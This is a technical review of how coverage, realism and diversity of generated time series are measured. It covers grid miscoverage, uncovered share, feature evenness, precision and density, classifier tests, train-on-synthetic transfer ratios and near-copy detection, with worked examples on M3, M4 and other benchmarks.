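A researcher who has generated a set of series needs to know which real series are unlike anything in it. Kang and colleagues count the occupied cells on a map, while Sprangers and colleagues count the real series that fall in cells with no generated series. Bahrpeyma and colleagues use no real data and count combinations of feature values. Each method gives a share between 0 and 1, but the shares measure different things and respond differently to sample size, grid and projection.

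### Counting cells on a shared map

To compare two sets A and B, Kang and colleagues place both on one t-SNE map and cut the combined range of each axis into 30 equal intervals, which gives 900 cells. The miscoverage of A over B is the share of the 900 cells that contain at least one series from B and none from A:

$$\text{miscoverage}_{A/B}=\frac{1}{900}\sum_{i=1}^{900}(1-I_{i,A})\,I_{i,B}$$

Here *I* is 1 if the set has a series in cell *i*, and 0 otherwise. If B occupies 200 cells and A has series in 170 of them, the miscoverage of A over B is 30 / 900 = 0.033. The miscoverage of B over A is usually different, because A may occupy cells that B misses.

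The next table compares the generated series with M4. The cell counts in brackets are the miscoverage values multiplied by 900.

| Frequency | Generated series | M4 series | Generated set over M4 | M4 over generated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 20,000 | 23,000 | 0.017 (15 cells) | 0.053 (48 cells) |
| Quarterly | 20,000 | 24,000 | 0.013 (12) | 0.079 (71) |
| Monthly | 40,000 | 48,000 | 0.030 (27) | 0.061 (55) |
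| Weekly | 10,000 | 359 | 0.001 (1) | 0.456 (410) |

At every frequency, fewer cells contain only M4 series than contain only generated series. Kang and colleagues conclude that their series are more diverse than the existing collections. Size does not explain the result for yearly, quarterly and monthly data, where M4 has more series than the generated set. The weekly comparison is much weaker, for reasons given below.

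The generated series improve modestly on M4's coverage at the first three frequencies, where M4 already covers about nine tenths of the cells they occupy. The improvement over M3 is far larger. M3 does not cover 548 of the cells occupied by the generated yearly series (0.609), 510 of those occupied by the quarterly series (0.567) and 439 of those occupied by the monthly series (0.488).

Kang and colleagues also compared the sets one feature at a time and found that the generated values spanned those of every real collection. That check can't detect missing combinations of features. A generated set could include strong trends and strong seasonality but never both in the same series, and still pass.

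### The effect of dividing by all 900 cells

The denominator of miscoverage counts all the cells on the grid, including those that neither set occupies, so miscoverage over a small set B is always low. NNGC1 has 11 yearly series, which occupy at most 11 of the 900 cells, so no set can have a miscoverage over it above 11 / 900 = 0.012. M3's miscoverage over NNGC1 is only 0.008, even though M3 misses about 7 of the 11 or fewer cells that NNGC1 occupies.

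Dividing by the number of cells that B occupies would solve this. Kang and colleagues don't report that number, but it can be estimated from their other values. For example, NNGC1 misses 47 of M1's yearly cells, and M1 misses 7 of NNGC1's. NNGC1 occupies at most 11 cells, so the two share at most 4, and M1 occupies between 47 and 51. The same calculation for the other collections shows how much of each one M3 misses. The results are approximate because the grid is redrawn to fit each pair.

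| Yearly series in | Series | Miscoverage of M3 over it | Cells M3 misses | Cells it occupies | Share of its cells that M3 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNGC1 | 11 | 0.008 | 7 | at most 11 | at least 64% |
| M1 | 181 | 0.041 | 37 | about 50 | about 75% |
| Tourism | 518 | 0.106 | 95 | about 115 | about 83% |
| M4 | 23,000 | 0.550 | 495 | about 605 | about 82% |

M3's miscoverage is about 70 times as high for M4 as for NNGC1, yet M3 misses most of the cells occupied by each of the other collections. The low values in the NNGC1, M1 and Tourism columns of the published results therefore reflect the small size of those collections as much as any similarity.

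The distortion is small for M4 because its series fill at least 600 of the 900 cells in the yearly, quarterly and monthly comparisons. With the corrected divisor, the generated set misses about 2.5% of the cells that M4 fills in the yearly comparison, compared with the published 1.7%. The corrected figures are about 1.8% for quarterly data and 4.5% for monthly data. The main finding about M4 still holds.

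### Counting combinations of features

Bahrpeyma and colleagues object that GRATIS measures diversity only relative to a reference collection, and only after reducing the features to two dimensions, which makes it hard to tell which original features a gap in coverage involves. They work with the features directly and use no real series.

Five features are computed for each generated series, and the values of each feature are sorted into categories. One is the exponent from detrended fluctuation analysis, which measures long memory and is about 0.5 for pure noise and about 1.5 for a random walk. Another is spectral entropy, which is not scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

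| Feature | Category boundaries | Share of series in each category | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral entropy | 1, 9 | 0.42, 0.28, 0.29 | 0.98 |
| Kurtosis (how heavy the tails are) | −0.3, 0.3 | 0.59, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Skewness (asymmetry) | −0.3, 0.3 | 0.07, 0.58, 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Normality of the changes between values | 0.02 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Long-memory exponent | 0.45, 0.55, 0.95, 1.05, 1.45, 1.55 | 0.017, 0.012, 0.092, 0.035, 0.190, 0.067, 0.584 | 0.65 |

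The evenness of a feature with *S* categories is the entropy of the shares *p*, divided by the highest value it could have:

$$\text{evenness}=-\frac{1}{\log S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}p_i\log p_i$$

The score is 1 when every category holds the same number of series and 0 when one category holds them all. It is 0.88 for the normality of the changes, where the two categories hold 70% and 30% of the series. Bahrpeyma and colleagues report the average over the five features, 0.83, as the diversity of their set.

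The score depends on the category boundaries. The long-memory exponent has the lowest evenness partly because it has seven categories, and 58% of the series fall into the top one. Merging the seven into three (below 0.95, from 0.95 to 1.55, and above 1.55) would raise its evenness from 0.65 to about 0.85 and the overall score from 0.83 to 0.87.

Evenness also doesn't measure how features combine, as Bahrpeyma and colleagues point out. If half the series have high skewness and high kurtosis and the other half are low on both, each feature has a perfect evenness score of 1, yet the set contains only two of the four possible combinations.

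They therefore add a coverage rate, the share of all possible combinations that contain at least one series. The categories allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 7 = 378 combinations, and the generated set reaches 72% of them, or about 272. Unlike an empty cell on a t-SNE map, an empty combination has a plain description, such as a series with the memory of pure noise, heavy tails and a long left tail, so a researcher can try to generate a series that fits it.

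The coverage rate doesn't measure whether the generated set includes the combinations found in real series. The roughly 106 missing combinations may include some that no series can have and others that are common in practice. The categories at the ends are also very wide. Series with a kurtosis of 0.4 and 40 fall into the same category, although the second has far more extreme outliers. To test coverage of real data, a researcher could sort M4 into the same 378 combinations and count how many of the ones found in M4 are missing from the generated set, which Bahrpeyma and colleagues did not do.

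### Counting the real series left out

The uncovered share counts series instead of cells. With *n* real series in total, of which *nᵢ* lie in cell *i*, it is

$$\text{uncovered share}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}n_i\,(1-I_{i,\text{comparison}})$$

A cell with 40 real series counts 40 times as much as a cell with one. Theodorou and colleagues used this measure to compare retailers, and Sprangers and colleagues used it to compare generated series with M4. The second group placed 300 M4 series at each frequency on a 30-by-30 grid, with axes from a principal component analysis of those 300 series. They then added a sample from their generated set and counted how many of the 300 were in cells that contained no generated series.

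They repeated the calculation with an equally large sample of other M4 series at the same frequency. This sample serves as a baseline, because even real series from the same collection leave some cells empty. The results are averages over three repetitions.

| Frequency | Series in each sample | Uncovered by the full generated set | Uncovered by generated sample | Uncovered by real sample | Gap between the two samples |
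|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 114 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Monthly | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Quarterly | 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Weekly | 59 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Daily | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The hourly gap is by far the largest, which fits the shortage of daily cycles in the generated hourly series. The full generated set has about 1,060 series, nine times as many as the real sample of 114, but it leaves about twice as many hourly series uncovered as the sample does. Adding more series from the same generators would therefore be an inefficient way to close the gap. Sprangers and colleagues later added daily cycles to the generated series but did not recalculate coverage, so nobody knows how much of the gap the cycles fill.

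The monthly gap of 0.26 has received less attention, but it is based on much larger samples. More than a third of the monthly M4 series have no generated series in their cell, and using the full generated set barely changes that share.

The daily gap is small, but M4's near-copies can inflate it. If a daily series is in the set of 300 and its near-copy is in the real sample, the copy covers it, which lowers the share that the real sample leaves uncovered. The effect can't be large in absolute terms, because the generated sample leaves only 10% uncovered.

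When Sprangers and colleagues measured the gap as a share of all grid cells instead, hourly data no longer had the largest gap. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| | Real series | Cells they occupy | Cells the generated set misses | Real series in those cells | Uncovered share | Share of all 900 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 300 | 70 | 10 | 240 | 80% | 1.1% |
| Monthly | 300 | 150 | 45 | 90 | 30% | 5.0% |

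The real hourly M4 series fall in a few cells, so a generated set that misses ten cells leaves out most of them, whereas the monthly series are spread out enough that missing 45 cells leaves out fewer than a third. The hourly series probably cluster because nearly all of them have a strong daily cycle.

Counting series is the better measure when a generated set has to stand in for a given collection, because a set that misses 80% of the collection's series is a poor substitute. For finding unusual combinations of features that a benchmark lacks, counting cells is better because it gives rare kinds of series the same weight as common ones.

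### Sample size and number of cells

Even a sample from exactly the same source as the real series leaves some of them uncovered. If a fraction *pᵢ* of the series from that source fall in cell *i*, and the comparison sample has *m* series, the expected uncovered share is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^m$$

Suppose that the series spread evenly over a tenth of the grid. That means 40 cells on a 20-by-20 grid, 90 cells on a 30-by-30 grid and 160 cells on a 40-by-40 grid. The formula gives these uncovered shares for a sample that matches the real series perfectly:

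| Series in the comparison sample | 20 × 20 grid | 30 × 30 grid | 40 × 40 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 22% | 52% | 69% |
| 114 | 6% | 28% | 49% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |

With 114 series, a perfect generator would leave 6% or 49% uncovered, depending only on the grid. An uncovered share of 30% can therefore be excellent for a small sample and poor for a large one. SynForecast corrects for much of this by including a real sample of equal size in its comparison, since both samples then have the same grid and number of series.

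The weekly row of SynForecast's table shows the effect in real data. M4 has only 359 weekly series, so setting aside 300 for evaluation left 59 for the baseline. Going from 59 generated series to the full set cuts the uncovered share from 0.44 to 0.09. The weekly gap of 0.14 is therefore weak evidence of how well the full generated set covers weekly data.

The same problem affects the most striking number in the GRATIS comparison, M4's weekly miscoverage of 0.456 over the generated set. The generated weekly series occupy about 520 cells, but M4 has only 359 weekly series, so it must miss at least 160 cells, a miscoverage of 0.18. If M4's series were scattered uniformly at random over the 520 cells, they would miss about 260, or 0.29. More than half of the 0.456 could therefore come from M4's small number of weekly series. Comparing 359 randomly chosen generated series with the rest would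 show how much does, but Kang and colleagues do not report such a test.

*Synthetic Series-Symbol Data Generation for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) compares its generated data with the Monash archive on six features. Raising the number of generated segments from 100,000 to 200,000 widened the area they covered, which then extended past the archive in places. The generator was the same in both runs, so the area grew only because the sample was larger. The paper concludes that its data cover the entire space of time series representations, but a comparison with one archive on six features can't establish that.

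Sprangers and colleagues repeated their comparison on grids with 20, 30 and 40 intervals per axis, and hourly data had the largest gap each time. This supports the ranking but not the exact size of the gap. The uncovered share for hourly data ranged from 0.60 to 0.85 across repetitions with different samples, so the average of 0.72 is a rough figure. The gap of 0.48 was just short of the 0.50 they had predicted before the experiment, but a difference of 0.02 is too small to be meaningful given that spread.

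A grid that stretches to include every series is also sensitive to outliers, and one bad series can improve the score. If all series on a map lie between 0 and 10 on both axes, each of the 30 intervals is a third of a unit wide. If the generator then adds a series at (60, 60), the intervals become two units wide, and all the other series fall within 25 of the 900 cells. The miscoverage of the generated set over the real one can then be at most 25 / 900 = 0.028, lower than the 0.030 that GRATIS achieved on monthly M4. This is less of a problem on a t-SNE map, which doesn't keep outliers at their true distance, than on a map from principal component analysis.

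Evaluations of image generators and other generative models often avoid grids. *Position* (2025), which argues that all current metrics of this kind are flawed, reviews pairs of metrics in which one measures how realistic the samples are and the other how much of the real distribution they cover. One of the most popular pairs is density and coverage, by Naeem and co-authors. In their coverage metric, a real point counts as covered if some generated point is no farther from it than its *k*-th nearest real neighbor. This works in the full feature space, without a map.

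It also has a known baseline. If *N* real and *M* generated series come from the same source, a real series is uncovered only when its *k* nearest neighbors among all the others are real. The probability is

$$\frac{(N-1)(N-2)\cdots(N-k)}{(N+M-1)(N+M-2)\cdots(N+M-k)}$$

With 300 real series and *k* = 5, a perfect generator leaves about 20% of the real series uncovered if it supplies 114 series, 3% if it supplies 300, and less than 0.1% if it supplies 1,000. This baseline does not depend on the shape of the data, so a researcher can calculate it even when there are no spare real series, as with weekly M4. The measure still depends on which features define the distance and how the researcher scales them.

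A known baseline is one form of calibration. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) gives the lack of calibration as one reason existing quality metrics are hard to interpret. It proposes versions of density and coverage whose scores fall linearly as the proportion of poor samples rises, so a score can be read as an equivalent proportion of good samples. The grid measures used for time series lack this property, so halving the number of missing kinds of series does not necessarily halve the miscoverage or the uncovered share.

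### Features and projection

Every coverage figure depends on which features are measured. The GRATIS features include series length and seasonal period, and the generated set matches M4 on both by design, which improves its score regardless of how good the mixture models are. The features don't include the share of zeros, and M4 has no intermittent series, so the low miscoverage over M4 is not evidence that the generated set covers sales series for slow-selling products.

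Series with undefined features can also be dropped from the calculation, so they count as neither covered nor uncovered. At the weekly frequency, Sprangers and colleagues dropped 54 to 56 of SynForecast's 300 evaluated series for this reason. If the dropped series differ from the rest, for example because they are short, the coverage figure describes an easier collection than the one it is reported for.

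The projection then discards part of the information in the features. Talagala and colleagues fitted a principal component analysis to generated series together with M1 and M3, then placed M4 on the resulting map. The two axes kept 51.3% of the variance in the features for yearly data, 48.7% for quarterly, 48.3% for monthly, and between 43% and 49% for the other three frequencies. Two series in the same cell can therefore differ in about half of what the features measure, so a covered cell is weaker evidence of coverage than an empty cell is of a gap.

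The choice of series used to fit the axes also matters. Axes fitted to real series follow the directions in which real series differ from each other. A property that nearly all real series share may get little weight, so generated series without it can land among them. Axes fitted to generated series follow the differences among those series, and may place real series close together even if they differ in ways that the generated series don't.

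Talagala and colleagues reached a much more favorable result for hourly data than Sprangers and colleagues did. They found that M4's hourly series fell within the region of their generated series, while SynForecast's sample left 72% uncovered. The two studies differ in almost everything that affects coverage:

| | Talagala and colleagues | Sprangers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | mixture autoregressive models with daily and weekly periods | 54 configurations, few of them periodic |
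| Generated hourly series | 10,000 | 114, or about 1,060 in the full set |
| Axes fitted to | the generated series | 300 M4 series |
| Judgment | by eye, from the outline of the region | by counting series in empty cells |

Most of the difference may well come from the generators, since one aimed for daily cycles and the other largely lacked them. But a region can enclose M4's series in its outline and still have holes where those series lie, which only counting cells would reveal. The two results do not show which generator covers hourly data better.

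With principal component analysis, a researcher can trace a gap back to the features, which answers part of Bahrpeyma and colleagues' objection. Talagala and colleagues used each feature's weight in the axes, and maps colored by feature, to explain why some M4 series fell outside the generated region. Of these, the yearly series were unusually long, the quarterly series had strong trends, and the monthly series had weak seasonality. They suggested filling the monthly gap by generating series with a seasonal strength between 0.1 and 0.3. The gap in length is easier to fix, because a generator can run for longer.

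The number of series in a group affects how much space the group takes up on a t-SNE map, because t-SNE adjusts the width of each series' neighborhood so that every series has about the same number of neighbors, which spreads crowded groups out. Kang and colleagues mapped generated and real series together, so doubling the number of generated series would tend to enlarge the area they occupy. M4's miscoverage over the generated series could then rise even if the generator produced no new kinds of series.

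Studies of pretrained forecasters often use UMAP, a newer method also designed to keep neighbors together, and judge coverage by looking at the map. *TempoPFN* (2025) sampled up to 10,000 series from each of its generators and from each of three benchmark collections, computed tsfresh features and mapped them together. The real clusters lay on top of the generated ones. The paper also reports silhouette scores, which compare each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the groups are separate, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The scores were −0.054 on a two-dimensional map and −0.001 on a three-dimensional one with a different spacing setting.

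These scores support the claim of broad overlap and vary little between the two maps. However, they can't replace a count of uncovered series, because a silhouette score is an average over all points and would hardly change if a small group of real series had no generated neighbors.

*Tafsut* (2026) made a more careful comparison. For each of two benchmarks, it took about 32,700 stretches of real data and the same number of generated ones, with a matching distribution of history lengths. It marked an area as covered only where the generated series were dense enough. Some real clusters still extended beyond the covered areas. The map's coordinates are internal values of the paper's own forecasting model, not named features, so a reader can't tell what those clusters have in common. Each benchmark also has its own map, so an empty area on one doesn't correspond to the same area on the other.

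Other maps have their own limitations. The symbolic-data study above used Radviz, which places the features around a circle and positions each series by the relative size of its feature values. A series with a value of 0.1 on all six features and one with 0.9 on all six both land in the center, so series that overlap on the map can still be very different.

Without a baseline, a researcher can also read a partial gap as a success. On t-SNE maps of twelve datasets, *REGEN* (2026) found that the generated and real series lay close together but did not fully overlap. It attributes some of the separation on the smaller datasets to the number of series and the variability of two-dimensional maps, and argues that incomplete overlap may be a good sign because the generated series add something new. Both explanations are possible, but the generator may also have missed part of the real data. Splitting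 the real series into two random halves and mapping one against the other would show how much separation to expect from sample size alone.

### Reporting a coverage figure

A reader needs the following to interpret a coverage figure:

- the number of series in both sets, and the direction of the comparison
- the number of cells the real set occupies, so that the reader can change the divisor
- the share of real series left uncovered as well as the share of cells
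- the same figure for a real sample of equal size, or a calculated baseline where there are too few real series
- the features, and how many series were dropped because a feature was undefined
- the projection, the series it was fitted to and, for principal component analysis, the variance it keeps
- the range of results over repeated samples and several grid sizes

The yearly GRATIS figure of 0.017 shows why the share of series matters. The generated set misses 15 cells that M4 occupies, but Kang and colleagues do not report how many of the 23,000 yearly M4 series lie in those cells. The number is at least 15 and could be in the thousands.

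## Checking that generated series are realistic and diverse

A generated set can cover every region where real series lie and still consist mostly of series unlike any real ones. Kang and colleagues suggest measuring realism as one minus the miscoverage over a rich real collection, which gives 1 − 0.017 = 0.983 for the yearly M4 data. This figure is another measure of coverage, because miscoverage rises only when a cell with real series has no generated series. A generator that scattered series over the whole map would therefore score 1, even if most of them were unrealistic.

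Realism depends instead on how many generated series have real ones nearby. In an invented example, a map has 25 cells, and 100 real series occupy five of them, with 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 series. Four generators each supply 100 series. Precision is the share of generated series in cells that contain real series. Recall is the share of real series in cells that contain generated series, or one minus the uncovered share.

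| Generator | Where its series fall | One minus miscoverage | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 4 in every cell | 1.00 | 100% | 20% |
| Close match | 90 across the five real cells, 10 elsewhere | 1.00 | 100% | 90% |
| Narrow | 50 in each of the two fullest real cells | 0.88 | 70% | 100% |
| Off target | 50 in each of two cells without real series | 0.80 | 0% | 0% |

One minus miscoverage can't tell the scattered generator from the close match, and it gives 0.80 to a generator that misses every real series.

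GRATIS also reports miscoverage in the other direction, of M4 over the generated set. About 7% of the cells that the generated yearly series occupy (48 of roughly 650) contain no M4 series. The share is about 10% for quarterly data and 8% for monthly data. Kang and colleagues treat these cells as evidence of diversity, but the same cells lower precision. The figures count cells, so they don't show how many generated series lie outside M4's region.

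### Precision and recall without a grid

Researchers who evaluate image generators ran into the same confusion. Their most popular score, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images with a single number. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) gives the example of a generator that produces sharp faces of men only, which may score the same as one that produces blurry faces of both sexes. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) proposed splitting the comparison into two numbers.

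The usual version of precision and recall uses neighborhoods instead of grid cells. Each real point's neighborhood extends to its *k*-th nearest real neighbor, and precision is the share of generated points that fall inside at least one of these neighborhoods. Recall is the share of real points that fall inside at least one neighborhood built the same way around the generated points.

An isolated real series can inflate precision, as Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) show in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*. Suppose five real series have seasonal strengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and *k* = 2. The second-nearest neighbor of the series at 0.9 is 0.6 away, so its neighborhood covers everything above 0.3. Generated series at 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85 all fall inside it, so precision is 100% even though only one of the five real series is close to them.

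Naeem and colleagues therefore count how many neighborhoods each generated series falls into. With *M* generated series, their density measure is

$$\text{density}=\frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(\text{number of real neighborhoods that contain generated series } j)$$

The four generated series above lie in one neighborhood each, so the density is 4 / (2 × 4) = 0.5. A generated series at 0.25 lies in four neighborhoods, so its density alone would be 4 / 2 = 2. If the real and generated series come from the same distribution, density averages 1.

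*Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (2023) finds that precision and recall can stop measuring realism and diversity when there are many features. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles to each other. Suppose the series lie in random directions from the center, with every real series 10 units away and every generated series 9 units away. The two sets don't overlap, so precision and recall should both be 0%. But two real series are about 14.1 apart, two generated series 12.7, and a real and a generated series 13.5. Since 13.5 is less than 14.1, every generated series falls inside real neighborhoods, and precision is 100%. Since 13.5 is more than 12.7, no real series falls inside a generated neighborhood, and recall is 0%.

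The forty or so GRATIS numbers are correlated, so the effect is probably weaker there than in this extreme case. But *Position* ran 14 simple tests on six pairs of such measures, including density and coverage, and every measure failed many of them. As with coverage, running the chosen measure on two random halves of the real collection shows what a perfect generator would score.

### Comparing features one at a time

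The simplest check compares the distribution of each feature in the real and generated series. It detects trends that are too smooth or seasonality that is too weak, and it shows which feature is at fault. It misses unrealistic combinations of feature values and anything the chosen features don't measure.

Vale, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Time Series Generation via Complex Networks*, ran a stricter check on pairs of series. Their generator sorts the values of a series into bands, counts how often a value in one band precedes a value in another, and produces a new series by moving between bands with the same frequencies. They simulated 100 series of 10,000 values from each of eleven statistical models, generated a counterpart for each, and compared eight features within each pair.

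For one of the models, a second-order autoregression, the median differences were small on most features, at 0.025 for strength of trend, −0.006 for entropy and −0.008 for the first autocorrelation. But the sum of the squares of the first ten autocorrelations was too high by 0.955. The model's coefficients, 1.5 and −0.75, produce a cycle of about 12 steps, so values five steps apart have a correlation of about −0.36. In a first-order autoregression, where each value depends on the past only through the previous value, the same first autocorrelation gives a correlation of about +0.46 at five steps. The generated series had lost the cycle, and a researcher who checked only trend, entropy and first autocorrelation would not have noticed.

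Statistical significance is a poor guide here. Vale and colleagues found a significant difference in entropy for a simple first-order autoregression, but the median difference was only 0.001. With 100 pairs of very long series, a test detects differences far too small to affect a forecast.

### The nearest real series

Kang and colleagues also plot generated series next to the M4 series with the closest features, as evidence of realism. The plots show details that no feature describes, so a reader can see if a generated series has jagged steps or a seasonal pattern that real series never have.

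Kang and colleagues plot generated series with their nearest real series, but the plots don't show the distance between them, and the nearest real series may be far away. They also plot only a few examples from each frequency, and they center and rescale every series first, so a generated series that falls to −400 can look the same as one that stays positive.

Measuring the distance from every generated series to its nearest real one removes the first two problems. For comparison, a researcher also measures the distance from each real series to its nearest other real series. Suppose 95% of real series have another real series within 1.2 units. If 40% of the generated series have no real series within that distance, a large part of the generated set lies outside the region covered by the known real series. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) recommends distances of this kind for images, measured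 separately from generated to real and from real to generated. The result still depends on the features and their scaling.

### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

Another check is to train a classifier to tell real series from generated ones and test it on series it hasn't seen. The usual discriminative score is the absolute difference between the classifier's accuracy and 0.5, so it is 0.40 if the classifier labels 90% correctly and 0 if it does no better than guessing. Some studies replace accuracy with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random series from one set above a random series from the other. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) used the AUC on intensive-care records. Scores ranged from 0.282 to 0.427 for one generator and from 0.003 to 0.057 for the best.

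A classifier trained to tell real series from generated ones can find differences that nobody thought to measure, including unusual combinations of features. But it doesn't account for how much those differences matter. If real sales are whole numbers and generated sales have decimals, the classifier can reach 100% accuracy, although rounding would remove the difference and hardly affect any forecast. Low accuracy may mean only that the classifier was weak or had too little data.

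In *STEB*, Stenger, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable such measures are. They distorted real datasets step by step, for example by adding noise or removing classes of series, and checked whether each measure responded in the expected direction. A reliability of 1 means it always did. The table shows some of the results for realism and for privacy, where a measure must detect that a generated set reveals its training data.

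| Measure | Reliability for realism | Reliability for privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Classifier on numerical summaries of the series | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Density | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Precision | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Training on synthetic data, testing on real data | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Discriminative score, with a recurrent network | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Authenticity, a measure of novelty | 0.05 | 0.67 |

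The standard deviations of these reliabilities across tests were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, so only large gaps are meaningful. The choice of classifier mattered a lot, with two classifiers scoring 0.74 and 0.33 on the same task. For most measures, changing the method of turning series into numbers changed the score by more than 1,000%, but the scores from one classifier based on decision trees changed by only about 10%.

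Real data can fail this check too. *MarathonTS* (Varshavskiy, Shulgin and colleagues, 2026) treated a later stretch of each real series as if it were generated, and its discriminative score was no better than that of most synthetic series. Conditions change over time, so a classifier can separate later data from earlier data. A discriminative score therefore needs a real-against-real baseline, as coverage does.

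### Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

*CENTS* (2025), which studies household electricity use, notes that generated data may not be able to replace real data even if it resembles it. A more direct check of whether it can is to train one model on generated series and another on real series, then compare their errors on the same real test data.

For MarathonTS, a benchmark built around this idea, Varshavskiy and colleagues took the last 10,000 hours of each of nine hourly datasets, such as electricity load, road traffic and Bitcoin prices. They gave the first half to 30 methods, each of which returned a synthetic series of 5,040 hours. They then trained simple models on 14 tasks, such as forecasting the value 24 hours ahead or predicting an unusually large rise, and tested them on two later stretches of real data. For tasks scored by error, the transfer ratio is the error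 after training on real data divided by the error after training on synthetic data, so errors of 0.80 and 1.00 give a ratio of 0.8.

All 30 methods had median ratios significantly below 1, for classification and for regression on both real test stretches:

| Method | Median transfer ratio |
|---|---|
| zEDGE_TS, the best method | 0.95 |
| Diffusion-TS, trained on each dataset | 0.74 |
| Best method that joins windows from an open generator | 0.67 |
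| Timestral, a pretrained forecaster | 0.39 |

The researchers work for zypl.ai, the company that makes zEDGE_TS, and methods based on its generators took the first eleven places in the overall ranking. The code for these methods is not public, and a second run on other hardware left them out. The conclusion that real training data still work better is better supported, because it held for every method.

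The check caught a fault that a plot might not show. TimesFM and Timestral, as used here, return a smooth median forecast that rarely contains a large rise. For 22% of the models trained on TimesFM's series and 31% of those trained on Timestral's, the training data contained only one class, so the models could not learn to distinguish the classes. TimesFM's series were still typically more useful for training than series made by joining windows from the open generator, though they resembled the real data no more closely. They were typically less useful than series made by joining windows from zypl.ai's own generator.

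Varshavskiy and colleagues tested 956 pairs of a resemblance measure and a type of task, and resemblance predicted usefulness in 388 of them. In the second run, with fewer generators, it predicted usefulness in none. When they compared the same generators, the typical correlation was about 0.2 in both runs, so the link is weak and depends on which generators are compared.

Vale and colleagues also trained classifiers on synthetic data, but to identify which of the eleven statistical models had produced a series. A random forest was 90.0% accurate after training on the original series and 89.3% after training on the generated ones, while a support vector machine's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 66.3%. The test series treated as real in this experiment were also simulated. A classifier can also be accurate even when the generated series have lost something important, because a series without its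 12-step cycle may still resemble its own class more than any other. The researchers did use real electricity records from 22 households, but judged the realism of the series generated from them only by looking at t-SNE maps.

Both designs test the generated series as training data rather than as a benchmark. A benchmark designer wants to know whether a method that performs best on generated series also performs best on similar real ones. A direct test is to rank the same models on both kinds of data and compare the rankings. Varshavskiy and colleagues include this test in the largest configuration of their benchmark, but their published results come from the smallest.

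### Near-copies of real series

A generator fitted to real data can score well on every check described so far by reproducing its training series. Copies have high precision, are hard for a classifier to tell from real data, and train models almost as well as the originals. In the STEB results, the measures that were best at assessing realism were poor at detecting leaks. In a benchmark, copies also bring back the leakage that synthetic data should prevent, because a pretrained forecaster may have been trained on the originals. GRATIS with random settings avoids this problem because it doesn't use the values of any real series.

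To check for copying, researchers measure the distance from each generated series to its nearest training series and compare it with the same distance for new real series. If the generated series are much closer, the generator has probably copied. Varshavskiy and colleagues reported the logarithm of the ratio of the two distances, so 0 means the generated and new real series are equally close to the training data, and a negative value means the generated series are closer. Every method scored between −0.31 and 0.28, and they found no exact copies.

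They also tested the detector on deliberate copies with added noise. With noise of 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations, the copies scored between −2.7 and −1.1 and stood out clearly. With noise of 0.5 standard deviations, or when copies made up no more than half of the series, the detector couldn't distinguish them from the rest. A separate warning flag, planned before the experiment, missed every deliberate copy. The absence of a warning therefore rules out wholesale copying but is only weak evidence against looser imitation.

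### What the features leave out

Features describe the shape of a series without its context, so some unrealistic series look normal on every feature map.

A generated series can match a real one in strength of seasonality and still lack its calendar effects. Easter falls in March in some years and in April in others, so its effect on a monthly sales series moves between the two months. A decomposition with a fixed 12-month season puts much of that effect into the remainder, where it looks like noise. If the generated series has ordinary noise there instead, a forecasting method that uses the dates of Easter would gain nothing from them. The generated calendar itself can also be wrong. One generator in MarathonTS produced the hour of the week along with each value, and the clock moved forward by exactly one hour in only 68% to 78% of steps.

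Features can also miss impossible values. Adding a constant to a series leaves most features unchanged, so unit sales of 3, 5, 2 and 4 have the same autocorrelations as −1, 1, −2 and 0, even though sales can't be negative. Features are just as poor at detecting decimals in series that should contain only whole numbers. Vale and colleagues' generator draws values from anywhere within a band, so it can produce 2.4 when the original series contains only counts. The generated versions of their count series still matched the originals to within 0.006 on trend, entropy and all the autocorrelation features. Simple checks for negative values, decimals and an implausible share of zeros find these faults more easily than features do.

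Features also don't show whether a pattern had an outside cause. A price cut can produce the same spike as random noise. With real data, a forecaster who knows the planned prices can predict the spike, but a generated series has no prices unless the designer simulates them. A benchmark without such information therefore favors methods that use only past values.

Finally, features describe each series alone, so they miss correlations between series. Suppose a shop sells 100 products, each with a forecast error of standard deviation 1. If the errors are independent, the error in total sales has a standard deviation of 10. If the weather affects all the products and gives each pair of errors a correlation of 0.3, that standard deviation is about 55. Generated series drawn independently, as in GRATIS, would make forecasts of the total look more than five times as accurate as they are, even if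 each series were perfectly realistic. Comparing the correlations between series in the real and generated sets would reveal this.

### Generated series where no real series lie

Some generated series fall in regions of the feature space that contain no real ones. Real series with those features may exist but not have been collected yet, or no real process may produce them. The combination of features is mathematically possible, since a generated series has it. Mathematical impossibility can explain only regions with neither real nor generated series, probably including some of the combinations missing from the set that Bahrpeyma and colleagues generated. No published study appears to have established which combinations real processes can't produce.

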